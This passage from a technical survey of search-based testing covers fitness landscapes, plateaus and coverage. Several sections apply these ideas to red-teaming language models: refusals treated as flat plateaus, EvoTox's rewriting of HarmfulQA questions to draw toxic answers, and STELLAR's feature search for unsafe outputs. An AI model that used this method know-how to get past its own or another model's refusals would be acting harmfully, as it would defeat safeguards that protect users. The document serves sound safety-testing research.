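Plateaus dominated most of the landscapes. On average, the score for a branch did not change during the first 20% of the walk, and a whole walk typically passed through only about five regions of equal fitness. Branches with more varied landscapes were easier to cover. The success rate of EvoSuite's search correlated with information content (0.49) and neutrality distance (−0.34), but barely with autocorrelation (0.04).

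On a landscape this flat, almost any variation helps, even though textbooks usually treat ruggedness as an obstacle. But the correlation doesn't prove that peaks guide the search. Albunian and colleagues suspect that many of the easy branches look rugged because they depend on simple conditions that flip back and forth as the test changes, which makes the branches easy to reach by accident.

They traced the plateaus to three features of the code. Tests cannot call a private method directly, so a branch inside it gives a constant score until some other call happens to reach it. Many methods also throw an exception, meaning they stop with an error, unless they receive carefully prepared objects. In methods containing hard branches, 42% of calls ended in an exception, compared with 8% for easy branches. The third cause was conditions on Boolean values.

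Sahin and colleagues repeated the analysis on 23 web services with 471,010 lines of code, using EvoMaster. They again took 30 walks of 1,000 steps and analysed 7,029 branches. Mean autocorrelation was 0.865. Mean neutrality distance was 0.82, so the longest stretch without a change in fitness averaged about 820 of the 1,000 steps. They also ran EvoMaster's search 30 times on each service and sorted the branches by whether the search and the random walks covered them in at least half of their runs.

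| Covered in at least half the runs by | Branches | Autocorrelation | Neutrality distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,429 | 0.763 | 0.651 |
| The search only | 1,047 | 0.908 | 0.923 |
| The random walk only | 116 | 0.787 | 0.639 |
| Neither | 4,437 | 0.981 | 0.980 |

The hardest branches have the highest autocorrelation, which is expected if autocorrelation mostly reflects plateaus. An autocorrelation of 0.865 is not good evidence that small changes to a web request give the search a reliable slope.

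The two averages also understate how flat these landscapes are. They give each service equal weight, although one, a grammar checker, supplies more than half of the branches and has a neutrality distance of 0.994. Giving each branch equal weight raises the overall mean from 0.82 to about 0.90. More importantly, the walks and searches reached 9,037 branches, but Sahin and colleagues excluded the 2,008 that no run covered. Some of these are impossible to cover, but the others are the hardest of the branches reached. Only 195 of the 2,008 compare two integers, the only type of condition that offers a clear slope. Most of the rest compare a value with zero or check whether an object exists. The averages also leave out branches whose conditions no test evaluated, and the score for those would never have changed.

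Web services seem to have flatter fitness landscapes than single classes because a test has to go through the service's public interface. A request to one address doesn't reach the branches behind other addresses. On one service, each test affected between 7% and 54% of the branches, and the remaining branches scored zero.

The size of the difference is uncertain. Albunian and colleagues defined neutrality distance as the number of level steps at the start of a walk, whereas Sahin and colleagues used the longest level stretch anywhere in the walk, which can't be shorter. Hard branches averaged 0.52 in the earlier study and 0.98 in the later one, and the change of definition accounts for an unknown part of that gap. Density-basin information for hard branches differs even more, at 0.96 in the 2020 study and 0.002 in the replication. Sahin and colleagues reviewed their code, found no error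 and asked the original team for the raw data, which was no longer available. Under the formula printed in both papers, an almost entirely flat walk scores close to zero, which fits the later figure better. The other measures also indicate that plateaus are the main problem, so that finding does not depend on density-basin information.

### The flag problem

A flag is a variable that is either true or false. Flags cause plateaus because they discard information. Vogl and colleagues give the example of a branch that runs only if a list is empty. The program calls isEmpty, which compares the list's size with zero and returns only true or false. A list with one entry is much closer to being empty than a list with ten, but isEmpty returns false for both, so both get the same branch distance of 1.

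Harman, in *Testability Transformation*, writes that the fitness landscape a flag produces may consist of a large plateau of low fitness and a small plateau of high fitness, with nothing to guide the search from one to the other. In the worst case, evolutionary search is no better than random testing. *FlagRemover* (2011) deals with flags set inside a loop, which are especially awkward because their final value may depend on many passes through the same code.

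The standard remedy is to rewrite the program. Harman, Hu and colleagues (2004) define a testability transformation as a change to the source code that helps a test generator find inputs, which are then run on the original program. In the list example, the rewritten condition could refer to the size directly, which restores the slope from ten entries down to none. Arcuri and Galeotti (2021), in *Enhancing Search-Based Testing With Testability Transformations For Existing APIs*, do the same for common library calls, including those that convert text to a date. Such a call ordinarily either accepts or rejects the text, and a random string is almost never a valid date.

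Vogl and colleagues automated the idea with "Certainty Booleans", which replace true and false with whole numbers. Positive numbers stand for true, the others stand for false, and the size of the number shows how far the program was from the opposite result. The program takes the smaller of two numbers for "and" and the larger for "or". The transformation changed the landscapes of the affected branches and made the search more successful on them. It hardly improved total coverage, because branches that depend on Booleans were much rarer than expected. Their rarity seems to conflict with the two landscape studies, in which the most common type of condition was the one that Java uses for Booleans. But that type also includes comparisons of an integer with zero, so there are probably fewer flags than its frequency suggests.

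*SHIFT* (Han, Sim and colleagues, 2026) changes the coordinates of the search without changing the program. When its hill climber gets stuck, it probes along one input variable in both directions to find where the flat region ends, then maps that region onto an interval about one unit long. If all the values from 200 to 700 have the same fitness, a single step in the new coordinates crosses all of them. Because the mapping is one-to-one, it neither moves nor duplicates the best input. On 38 Python programs, most of them chosen or written to be difficult, the method covered 95.84% of the targets within 20 seconds each, compared with 94.42% for plain hill climbing and 92.60% for a genetic algorithm. The advantage was larger on a program built around flat regions, where the figures were 100%, 83% and 57%.

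SHIFT works only with integer inputs, and it is hard to see how it could work with sentences. It has to keep moving in the same direction, from 200 to 201 to 202, until the score changes, and the paraphrases of a question have no such order. A feature such as politeness on a scale from 1 to 5 does have an order, but a search can try all five values. SHIFT also has to evaluate points across the plateau to find its edge, which takes little compute for a small Python function but much more for a large language model.

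### Is a refusal a flag?

A refusal is much like a flag, because the model processes the request in detail but the tester sees only "I can't help with that." If the judge gives every refusal the same score, the prompts that produce refusals form a large plateau of low fitness, and any prompts that produce harmful answers form a small region of high fitness elsewhere. Harman describes this landscape. Some services also use a separate filter that replaces each blocked answer with a fixed message, which makes the comparison nearly exact.

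There is one published map of prompt landscapes that uses a measure of harm. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, divided prompts into a 25 × 25 grid by two features of their phrasing and searched for the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 1. Three models, all of them small or by now outdated, gave three different pictures:

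- Llama-3-8B failed almost everywhere. Of the 394 cells that the search filled, 370 scored above 0.5, and the mean was 0.93.
- GPT-OSS-20B had a patchwork. Of 227 filled cells, 146 scored above 0.5, with safe cells scattered among them, and small changes to the features could switch the result.
- GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.50 in 15,000 queries, and its mean was 0.47. None of the other search methods that the researchers tried on it got past 0.50 either.

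The GPT-5-Mini result looks very much like a plateau. The researchers attribute the result to consistent refusals, and most cells lie in a narrow band just under the ceiling, which leaves little to guide a search. Llama-3-8B also has a plateau, but one of failures, so a tester hardly needs a search. Of the three models, only GPT-OSS-20B has much variation for a search to exploit, and that variation is abrupt.

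Munshi and colleagues describe the landscapes in general as smooth, but their evidence for this is limited. They define smoothness in terms of the two features or embeddings, and say that it does not refer to edits of the text. Each cell also shows only the best prompt found in it, so two adjacent cells can both contain a prompt that scores 0.9 while most nearby prompts are refused. The map therefore shows where failures exist, but not whether a small step from one prompt usually leads to another with a similar score.

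For testers who can read the model's probabilities, the likelihood score described earlier works roughly like a testability transformation. A refusal hides the probability that the model gave to answering, just as a flag hides a value that the program has already computed. The remedy is weaker for language models because a more probable target text is not necessarily more harmful, whereas a list of size zero is always empty.

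A tester without access to the model's probabilities depends on the judge to score some refusals higher than others. No one has shown that following these differences in score leads towards failures. If the differences only reflect how the refusals are worded, they are worse than a plateau because they will misdirect the search.

### Two landscapes for one task

The most detailed measurements of prompt landscapes concern ordinary tasks. Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, had Llama 3.2 read statements and decide whether each contained an error. The errors came in ten categories, such as grammar, arithmetic and physics. A prompt's fitness was its accuracy on 100 test cases, and a second copy of Llama 3.2 compared the answers with the known solutions.

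Hintze produced two sets of prompts for this task. The first came from a template that told the model to pay attention to certain categories of error. Each of the ten categories could be mentioned or left out, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 prompts. For the second, a language model wrote variations of existing prompts over 1,000 rounds, and an algorithm favoured those furthest from their nearest neighbours in the embedding.

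The two sets of prompts had different landscapes. Among the template prompts, the correlation between two prompts' accuracies declined smoothly as the distance between them grew, as expected from Premise 2. Among the diversified prompts, the correlation was low at short distances, peaked at a cosine distance of about 0.3 and then fell again. On that evidence, a close paraphrase predicted a prompt's accuracy less well than a moderately different prompt did.

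Hintze then simulated a person tinkering with a bad prompt. Random walks started from the 50 worst prompts in each set and moved only to prompts within a given distance, and Hintze recorded the best accuracy each walk encountered. Among the template prompts, steps of up to 0.063 were enough to raise accuracy from 0.458 to 0.61. Among the diversified prompts, accuracy stayed at about 0.086 until the permitted step reached 0.4 to 0.5, and then rose to 0.54.

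Hintze takes this as confirmation that the second landscape is rugged, so that a search taking small steps gets trapped on local peaks. At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. The algorithm had chosen the diversified prompts to be far apart, and the closest pair was 0.102 apart, so a walk limited to shorter steps could not leave its starting prompt. The walks also ignored fitness when choosing their next step, so the best accuracy they found depended on how many prompts they could reach, regardless of the landscape's shape. The "smooth" landscape is less encouraging than its label suggests, because its correlations stay below 0.2 at every distance in Hintze's plots, while the peak for the diversified prompts is several times higher.

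It is safer to conclude that smoothness depends on the set of prompts, X, and is not a property of the task. The model, test cases and scoring were the same for both sets, and only the prompts and the distances between them changed. A team that reports a smooth prompt landscape has shown this only for the prompts its own method generates.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured landscapes on three tasks: translating descriptions of financial formulas into code, labelling items in financial texts, and operating simulated apps. The prompts were instructions for the model DeepSeek-V3.1. They used the semivariogram, a tool from geology that averages the squared difference between pairs of measurements at a given distance:

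γ(d) = (1 / 2|P_d|) Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

Here P_d is the set of prompt pairs at distance d, and aᵢ and aⱼ are the two accuracies in a pair. If similar prompts perform similarly, γ is small at short distances and grows until it levels off. Zhu and colleagues fitted the curve

γ(d) = c₀ + c₁(1 − e^(−d/a))

in which a is the range, the scale on which the similarity fades. The constant c₀, called the nugget, is the difference that remains between prompts at practically no distance from each other, and it represents measurement noise.

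The range was 0.174 for the formulas, 0.180 for the apps and 0.663 for the labelling task. In the fitted model, the accuracies of two formula prompts have a correlation of 0.56 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.18 at a distance of 0.3. For the labelling task, the correlations at these distances are 0.86 and 0.64. These values leave out the nugget, so the correlation between measured accuracies is lower. Still, similar prompts tended to perform similarly, and the distance over which they did so varied nearly fourfold between tasks for the same model.

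This does not contradict Hintze's peak at intermediate distances, because the fitted exponential makes correlation fall steadily with distance whatever the data look like. Zhu and colleagues chose the semivariogram because the usual estimate of autocorrelation is unreliable when prompts form clusters with different average accuracies. The accuracies of Hintze's diversified prompts had several separate peaks, so clustering may have distorted that result. The *SAGE* samples contain only 58 to 96 prompts per task, all of which had ranked among the best at some point during an optimisation, so they describe only the parts of the landscape that successful searches passed through.

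Neither study measured harm, and two differences limit what their results imply about it. First, accuracy is an average over many questions, so a rewording that changes the outcome on 3 questions out of 100 moves it by at most 0.03. A search for harmful outputs commonly scores a single answer to a single request, so averaging doesn't smooth out such changes and the landscape should be rougher. Second, a model that is mediocre at spotting errors gets some right and some wrong with almost any prompt, whereas a model with good safety training refuses nearly every harmful request, which leaves large areas of the landscape without variation.

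It is therefore reasonable to expect landscapes for harm to be flatter over most of their area and more abrupt at the edges. The studies show that prompt landscapes can have usable structure, but a tester would have to measure that structure for the model being tested, using the same change operator as the search.

### Random answers as noise

So far f(x) has been a fixed number, but a language model's answers to the same prompt vary. The natural way to fit this into the triple is to define f(x) as the average score over all the answers the model might give to x, and treat each observed score as f(x) plus random noise.

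Noise makes a smooth landscape look rugged. Let V be the variance of f along a walk, σ² the average variance of the noise in one answer, and n the number of answers that the tester averages at each point. If the noise is independent from one answer to the next, then over a long walk

measured correlation ≈ true correlation × V / (V + σ²/n)

Suppose that an answer scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise, and that along some walk the chance of a harmful answer averages 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Then V is 0.0025 and σ² is 0.045. If neighbouring prompts have a true correlation of 0.9, the landscape is smooth, but a tester who takes one answer per prompt will measure a correlation of about 0.05 and wrongly conclude that neighbours are unrelated. The measured correlation rises to 0.47 with 20 answers per prompt and to 0.83 with 200.

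With a graded judge, noise can also hide a plateau. If every prompt in a region has the same f but the observed scores vary between 0.08 and 0.12, the walk has no two equal scores in a row. Neutrality distance then drops towards zero, and with ε set to 0, every fluctuation counts as a peak in the information measures. A tester can guard against this by scoring some prompts repeatedly and setting ε above the estimated spread, or by fitting a semivariogram and using its nugget to estimate the noise. A search that doesn't account for noise keeps prompts that scored well by chance, which is one source of overfitted tests.

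Making the model always choose its most probable next token would remove most of the noise, but it would also change the system under test. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 50 attempts may never do so under that setting. The fitness landscape would then contain only zeros and ones instead of graded probabilities, which recreates the flag problem.

When failures are rare, noise and plateaus become hard to tell apart. If one prompt fails once in a million answers and a neighbour fails once in 100,000, f slopes towards the neighbour. But both prompts will almost certainly score zero with any number of answers that a search could practically sample for each candidate, so the slope can't guide the search.

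## Does guided search beat random search?

A guided search has to score every input it tries, but it should need fewer tries than a random search. How many fewer depends on how much the score rewards partial progress (Premise 1) and how much of that progress remains after the input is next changed (Premise 2).

### What partial credit is worth

Suppose a prompt causes a failure only if it has six features, such as a certain topic, tone and language, and a random change supplies each one with probability 1/10. If every prompt that lacks any of them gets the same score, the search has to find all six at once. The chance of that is (1/10)^6, so it takes 1,000,000 trials on average.

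Now suppose the score rises with each feature and the search keeps every feature it gains. If the search works on one feature at a time, each takes 10 trials on average, so all six take 6 × 10 = 60 trials on average.

A score can also fall between these extremes. If it stays flat until the first three features are present together and then gives credit for each of the others, the expected cost is 10³ + 3 × 10 = 1,030 trials. The cost would be the same if the flat stretch came last. In general, if the score only responds after gaining m₁ features together, then another m₂ together, and so on, the cost is

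10^m₁ + 10^m₂ + …

The largest m dominates this sum. With six features, the search takes 2,000 trials if they are split into three and three, but 100,010 if they are split into five and one. A tester therefore gains most by breaking up the widest plateau, which for a language model is probably the plateau of refusals at the start.

The figure of 60 also assumes that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. Suppose instead that each feature the prompt already has survives a change with probability s, and that the search rejects any change that loses one. When the prompt has k features, a trial succeeds with probability s^k/10, so the expected number of trials is the sum of 10/s^k for k from 0 to 5.

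| Chance that a feature survives a change | Expected trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 630 |
| 0.1 | about 1,000,000 |

In the last row, a changed prompt is no more likely than a random one to have its parent's features, so the search does no better than chance, even though the score still gives full credit for every feature.

Guidance also doesn't help when failures are easy to find. If a failure needs only one feature, both searches take 10 trials. In this simple model, the advantage ranges from none to a factor of almost 17,000, and it is largest for rare failures. An experiment on a system that fails often is therefore weak evidence of how well a search would work on one that rarely fails.

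### Comparing two searches

Both kinds of search depend on chance, so researchers run each one many times and compare the two sets of results, usually with the Mann–Whitney test. The test pairs every run of method A with every run of method B and counts the pairs in which A did better, with a tie counting as half. If the methods perform alike, this count, called U, should be close to half the number of pairs. The p-value is the probability of getting a U at least as far from half by chance alone, and researchers usually call a difference significant if it is below 0.05. Because the test uses only the order of the results, a single extreme run has limited influence on it.

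The Vargha–Delaney effect size turns the same count into a share. With m runs of A and n runs of B,

Â = U / (m × n) = P(A better) + ½ P(tie)

A value of 0.5 means that neither method tends to win, and 1 means that every run of A beat every run of B. Corbo and colleagues, in their work on EvoTox, use the convention that an effect is small from 0.56, medium from 0.64 and large from 0.71.

For example, if three runs of A score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and three runs of B score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, A wins six of the nine pairs and ties one. U is 6.5 and Â is 0.72, which counts as a large effect. But with only three runs each, one side or the other would win all nine pairs by chance one time in ten, so no result could be significant. With six runs each, winning every pair has a p-value of about 0.002.

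The effect size, Â, measures how reliably A scores higher than B, not how much higher. If every run of A scores 0.301 and every run of B scores 0.300, Â is 1. Neither statistic can show which part of A made the difference. Whether the comparison can show that depends on what the researchers chose as B.

### Why chance did so well on Java classes

Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues (2018) tested this with EvoSuite in *Random or Evolutionary Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?* They sampled 1,000 Java classes from 110 open-source projects and could analyse 975. They ran each method 100 times on each class, for two minutes each time. Their random method generated tests at random and kept any that reached a new branch.

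| Method | Average branch coverage |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 69.10% |
| Chemical reaction optimisation | 68.87% |
| Random, with seeding | 68.76% |
| Random, without seeding | 65.22% |

Chemical reaction optimisation is a second evolutionary method and borrows some of its behaviour from simulated annealing. Seeding means reusing constants from the program's code. If a branch runs only when a string equals a particular password, a random string will almost never match, but a seeded one may.

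The genetic algorithm did significantly better than seeded random testing on 114 classes and significantly worse on 103. The average effect size was 0.51, where 0.5 means no difference.

The genetic algorithm also used seeding. If the researchers had compared it only with unseeded random testing, they would have found an advantage of 3.9 percentage points and might have credited it all to evolution, even though seeding alone accounts for 3.5 of those points. Similarly, an earlier study had found EvoSuite far ahead of Randoop, a random testing tool that does not use seeding. Shamshiri and colleagues suggest that most of that lead came from EvoSuite's engineering rather than its search algorithm.

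The gain was small mainly because the search lacked guidance. Of the 11,632 branching instructions in these classes, only 3,631 compared numbers in a way that could produce a gradient. The others checked, for instance, whether a condition was true or whether an object existed. The researchers classed a branch as a "gradient branch" if any run recorded a distance other than 0 or 1, and as a "plateau branch" otherwise. The genetic algorithm covered 5,037 gradient branches, and seeded random testing covered 4,548. Random testing did better on plateau branches, covering 3,817 to the genetic algorithm's 3,508.

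So evolutionary search helped where the score rose gradually toward the goal and hurt where the score was flat. The researchers attribute the harm to evolutionary search spending its time on variations of existing tests, while random search keeps producing new objects and new sequences of calls. A flat score provides no guidance to make up for that loss of variety.

Many of the classes were also too easy to show a difference between the methods. Seeded random testing covered 402 of them completely, slightly more than the genetic algorithm's 390. More time changed little. After ten minutes, the genetic algorithm averaged 69.81% coverage and random testing averaged 68.95%.

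### Keeping what the search has gained

The genetic algorithm was also at a disadvantage because it could lose tests that reached new branches. EvoSuite evolves whole test suites, so if a mutation makes a suite cover one new branch but lose two old ones, the suite's score gets worse and the search throws away the test that reached the new branch. Random testing avoids this because it keeps every test that covers something new.

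An archive fixes this problem. Whenever a test covers a new branch, the tool stores the test and removes that branch from the score, so the search can concentrate on the remaining branches. The figure of 60 trials assumes that the search keeps a feature once it has gained it, and the archive guarantees this. With an archive, the genetic algorithm did significantly better than random testing on 163 classes and worse on 75. Its coverage of plateau branches also improved, even though the archive does not give them a slope.

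Campos, Ge and colleagues found a clearer advantage for guided search in *An empirical evaluation of evolutionary algorithms for unit test suite generation*. They ran 13 evolutionary algorithms, each with an archive, on 308 non-trivial classes, with one minute per run and 30 repetitions. Average branch coverage was 69% for random testing, which adds one test at a time, and 73% for a random search that drew whole suites. The best algorithm that evolved whole suites reached 81%. DynaMOSA, which evolves single tests and treats each branch as a separate goal, had the highest coverage at 82%.

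The gap widened when the tools had to satisfy eight coverage criteria at once instead of one. DynaMOSA covered 86% of the goals, while random testing covered 45%. But when branch coverage was the only criterion, three of the 13 algorithms did worse than both random methods, despite being evolutionary. The weakest reached 61% coverage.

Campos and colleagues suspect that the archive and the harder classes explain why their result differs from the earlier one. They changed both at once, so their data can't show how much each contributed. The earlier study tested the archive separately, on ordinary classes, and found that it helped. Based on the calculation above, we would expect harder classes to favour guided search too, as long as the score gives partial credit.

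### EvoTox: rewriting and selecting

EvoTox looks for prompts that draw toxic answers from a language model. Each session starts with a question from HarmfulQA, a public dataset of about 1,900 questions that could lead to harmful answers. A second language model, the prompt generator, rewrites the question five times, each time aiming at a different kind of toxicity: racist, sexist, homophobic, insulting or general. The system under test answers each rewrite once, and the Perspective classifier scores the answers. The best rewrite replaces the current question in the next round if it scores at least as high. A session has ten rounds, or 50 tests, by which point the scores in preliminary runs had levelled off.

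The systems under test were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, all released between 2023 and early 2025. The researchers tried several prompt generators with each and ran 100 sessions per combination. They compared EvoTox with five baselines:

- random draws from HarmfulQA
- two other datasets of harmful requests
- a collection of handwritten jailbreak templates
- AutoDAN, an evolutionary attack that uses the model's internal probabilities (tried on every model except DeepSeek-V3).

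EvoTox reached significantly higher toxicity scores than every baseline on every model, with effect sizes above 0.9.

People agreed that the answers were toxic. Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists rated answers from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Answers to the original questions averaged 1.6, and answers to prompts from the last generation averaged 4.5. The sample was small (30 answers of each kind), and agreement between the raters was moderate (kappas of 0.42 and 0.43). Still, the gap is so large that the high Perspective scores are very unlikely to be just scoring errors that the search exploited.

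EvoTox's prompts also read fairly naturally. In pairwise comparisons, 81 people found them more fluent than the jailbreak templates and AutoDAN's prompts, and slightly less fluent than the original questions. The failures they reveal are therefore closer to ordinary use than those found with strings of odd characters.

These results don't show that the guidance worked. EvoTox rewrites HarmfulQA questions and then selects among the rewrites, whereas the random baseline sends the questions unchanged, so either the rewriting or the selection could have produced the gain. The human ratings have the same limitation because they compare evolved prompts with the original questions rather than with unselected rewrites.

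Rewriting probably matters a great deal here. One of the HarmfulQA questions asks about using number theory to get past a firewall. A model that answers it may do harm, but the answer will be polite, so Perspective will give it a low score. A rewrite that brings in racism or insults moves the conversation to a subject on which Perspective can give high scores. A single rewrite, without any selection, might therefore achieve much of the effect.

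The comparison with AutoDAN has a similar mismatch. AutoDAN searches for prompts that the model will answer rather than refuse, whether or not the answer is toxic. It had the lowest refusal rate of all the methods, but its toxicity scores were well below EvoTox's. EvoTox scored highest on toxicity, but it was the only method designed to maximise it.

Other results from the study help separate the effect of selecting prompts from the effect of rewriting them. Using an uncensored version of Vicuna as the prompt generator led to higher scores than letting the system under test rewrite its own prompts, with a medium effect size. The selection rule was the same in both cases, so this difference comes from the rewriter. Telling the prompt generator how its previous attempt had scored made no significant difference to typical results, although the highest scores came more often from sessions with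 this feedback. Adding a history of the last five rounds usually made the results worse.

Selection did favor some kinds of rewrite, however. With blind selection, each of the five kinds would have won about 20% of the time, but rewrites aimed at racism won up to 32% of the time and those aimed at homophobia up to 30%, depending on the model. This is evidence that the score separated better rewrites from worse ones. It also suggests a much simpler method, which is to find the kind of rewrite that works best on a model and then request only that kind.

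In EvoTox's tests, the average toxicity score rose from one generation to the next, but that would happen without any guidance. EvoTox replaces a parent only with a prompt that scores at least as high, so the recorded score can't fall. The best score from random search also rises as more prompts are tried.

### STELLAR: a cleaner comparison

STELLAR searches over features rather than editing sentences. The features describe content, style and "perturbation", which means deliberate damage such as typos or missing words. Each feature has a short list of possible values, which STELLAR turns into numbers. For example, if a restaurant's rating can be 3.5, 4, 4.5 or 5, a rating of 4 has index 1 (counting from 0) in a list of four, so it becomes 1/4. For features without a natural order, such as the type of venue, STELLAR uses the value's index as a label.

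Two parent vectors then exchange some of their values. Sorokin and colleagues give the example of (restaurant, Italian, rating 4) and (bar, German, rating 5). If these swap cuisines, the results are (restaurant, German, rating 4) and (bar, Italian, rating 5). Mutation replaces individual values and might turn the first parent into (bakery, French, rating 4). A language model then writes a sentence that fits the new vector, the system under test answers it, and a judge scores the answer. STELLAR also removes near-duplicate prompts so that it doesn't count the same failure many times.

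In the safety study, each prompt had eight features, with 5,600 possible combinations. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5-Chat, DeepSeek-V3 and three smaller models, running each method six times for two hours per run. On average, STELLAR's tests failed 2.2 times as often as those of the best baseline. The differences were significant and the effect sizes large.

The baselines included random search, a coverage-based tool called ASTRAL, and a third method that spreads its tests over combinations of four feature values. Random search is the most informative baseline because it draws its vectors from the same feature space as STELLAR. Both can use the same topics, styles and typos, so STELLAR's gain is much easier to attribute to selection than EvoTox's. Presumably STELLAR's search finds topics or styles that tend to get lower safety scores and combines them, which is the kind of partial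 credit described in the six-feature example.

But these failures were not rare. STELLAR's failure rate ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B. Dividing 27% by the average advantage of 2.2 suggests that the best baseline found failures in roughly 12% of its tests of GPT-5-Chat. Reducing the average number of tests needed to find a failure from about eight to four is useful, but it is little evidence of whether guided search could reduce that number from a million to a thousand.

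The search space was also small. It had 5,600 combinations, and a run executed about 1,000 tests, so a tester could have tried every combination once in fewer than six runs' worth of tests instead of searching.

The number of failures also depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini both guided the search and decided which tests had failed, so STELLAR may have favored tests that the model wrongly judged to be failures, which random search would not do. Some of STELLAR's advantage could therefore be false alarms, and the study does not measure how much.

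The methods that found more failures did not necessarily find more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues measured diversity by pooling the failures from all methods, grouping similar ones into clusters and calculating, for each method, the share of clusters that contained at least one of its failures.

| System under test | STELLAR | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% |
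| Mistral 7B | 82% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen | 86% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 96% |

Random search did better on four of the six models and equally well on a fifth. STELLAR evidently concentrated on certain regions and found many similar failures there, so finding more failures did not usually mean reaching more clusters. The researchers say random search keeps up only on weaker models, where failures are easy to trigger. GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model to make fail, fits that explanation. DeepSeek-V3 fits it less well, because it is one of the large models in the study and random search beat STELLAR on it by ten percentage points.

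STELLAR looked better on navigation assistants, where 13 features gave 11,664,000 combinations, too many to test exhaustively. Its failure rate there was on average 2.5 times that of the baselines, and its diversity was at least as high as theirs on every system. This fits the idea that guidance matters more in larger spaces, although failures were again common, at 24% to 39% of tests.

The researchers grouped the failures of BMW's own assistant into nine types and showed them to an expert with seven years of experience in testing such systems. Two types were new to the expert: misread place names, and technical output that drivers should never see. STELLAR found 83% of the place-name failures and 60% of the technical output failures, and the baselines found the rest. The 60% share is about what one would expect from STELLAR's higher failure rate alone, since a method that finds 2.5 failures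 for every one found by each of two baselines would account for 56% of the total.

### What a fair test needs

To show that guidance helps, an experiment has to remove only the guidance. For a search like EvoTox, this means running the same prompt generator with the same instructions for ten generations, but choosing each new parent at random. Rewriting the original question 50 times is not enough, because a tenth-generation prompt may differ from the original in ways that a single rewrite can't produce. If random selection did nearly as well as selection by score, the gain would come from the prompt generator, just as most of EvoSuite's lead over unseeded random testing came from seeding.

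A second baseline should send one unchanged prompt repeatedly, because the model's answers vary and repetition alone can produce a harmful one. If a prompt has a 2% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. A search that starts from this prompt and succeeds in 64% of its 50-attempt sessions may be no better than repetition. Neither EvoTox nor STELLAR was compared with this baseline, and both scored each prompt from a single answer.

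The methods should also have the same total budget, including calls to the prompt generator and the judge. EvoTox and its baselines all ran 50 tests, but generating prompts made EvoTox's tests take 22% to 35% longer on average, depending on the model. In the same time, a method that only draws ready-made questions could have run 61 to 68 tests. The extra tests are unlikely to matter when effect sizes exceed 0.9, but they could change the result when two methods perform similarly. STELLAR's fixed time limit avoids this problem, provided that the speed of the commercial services doesn't vary between runs.

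Equal budgets matter even more when a guided search scores each prompt repeatedly to reduce noise. With 20 answers per prompt, a budget of 1,000 answers covers only 50 prompts, while random search can try 1,000 prompts once each. The more accurate scores must then make up for trying a twentieth as many prompts. Trial runs to choose a search's settings also add to its use of the system under test. Campos and colleagues set aside 34 classes for tuning and left them out of the main comparison, so that the algorithms would not be tested on the same classes used to choose their settings.

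The judge that guides the search should not also decide which outputs count as failures. In EvoTox, human raters judged a sample of the answers, whereas STELLAR's safety results depend on the same model that guided the search. People could check equal-sized random samples of the failures reported by each method to see whether guided search produced more false alarms than random search.

Comparisons on rare failures also need a different measure of success. Suppose a guided search finds a failure in 20% of its runs and random search in 2%. In most pairs of runs, neither search finds a failure, and these ties keep the effect size down to about 0.59, which counts as small even though guided search succeeds ten times as often. The success rates themselves are more informative here, but measuring them takes many runs. In 100 runs, random search would be expected to succeed only twice, and it would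 have a 13% chance of not succeeding at all.

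## Coverage of code and of neurons

A search can produce hundreds of failures and still leave whole parts of a system untested, and its fitness scores don't reveal this. Premise 3 is that checking which items on a finite list have been covered exposes such gaps. In conventional software, the list usually comes from the code. The nearest equivalent in a neural network is the activity of its neurons, so researchers tried that first.

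### A fault that full coverage misses

Suppose a courier charges €5 per parcel and another €10 for parcels of 20 kg or more. A programmer writes this function:

```
def fee(weight):
    cost = 5
    if weight > 20:
        cost = cost + 10
    return cost
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute. One test with a 30 kg parcel executes every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests take, where each condition has one branch for true and one for false. The 30 kg parcel takes only the true branch, so branch coverage is 50% until the tester adds a test with, say, a 10 kg parcel.

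The function correctly returns 15 and 5, so both tests pass. The suite has full coverage but misses a fault. The programmer wrote > where the price list requires >=, so a parcel of exactly 20 kg costs €5 instead of €15.

Missing coverage is more informative, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line that it never executes. *Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) compares two security bugs. In Apple's "goto fail" bug, a duplicated line made the program skip the check of a server's signature. No test could execute that check, so a coverage report would have shown the gap, although a tester might have dismissed it as hard to test. In the Heartbleed bug, a program copied from memory the number of bytes stated in an incoming message, even if the message was shorter, and could give away passwords and keys. Tests with messages that state their true length can execute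 every line involved without revealing the bug.

### Coverage and the size of the suite

Many companies set coverage targets, and the US aviation regulator requires a strict form of coverage for the most critical airborne software. Such rules are based on the assumption that suites with higher coverage find more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested this assumption in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They used five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with 628 to 7,947 tests written by its developers. For each program, they drew 1,000 random subsets of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on), for a total of 31,000 suites.

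They measured each suite's effectiveness with mutants, which are copies of the program with one small artificial change, such as a negated condition. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test in the suite fails on it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. They excluded every mutant that the developers' full suite could not kill. This removed up to 35% of a program's mutants, probably including some real faults.

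They compared coverage with effectiveness using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of test suites in which the suite with higher coverage also kills more mutants, minus the share in which it kills fewer. A τ of 0.9 means that the two rankings agree on 95% of pairs.

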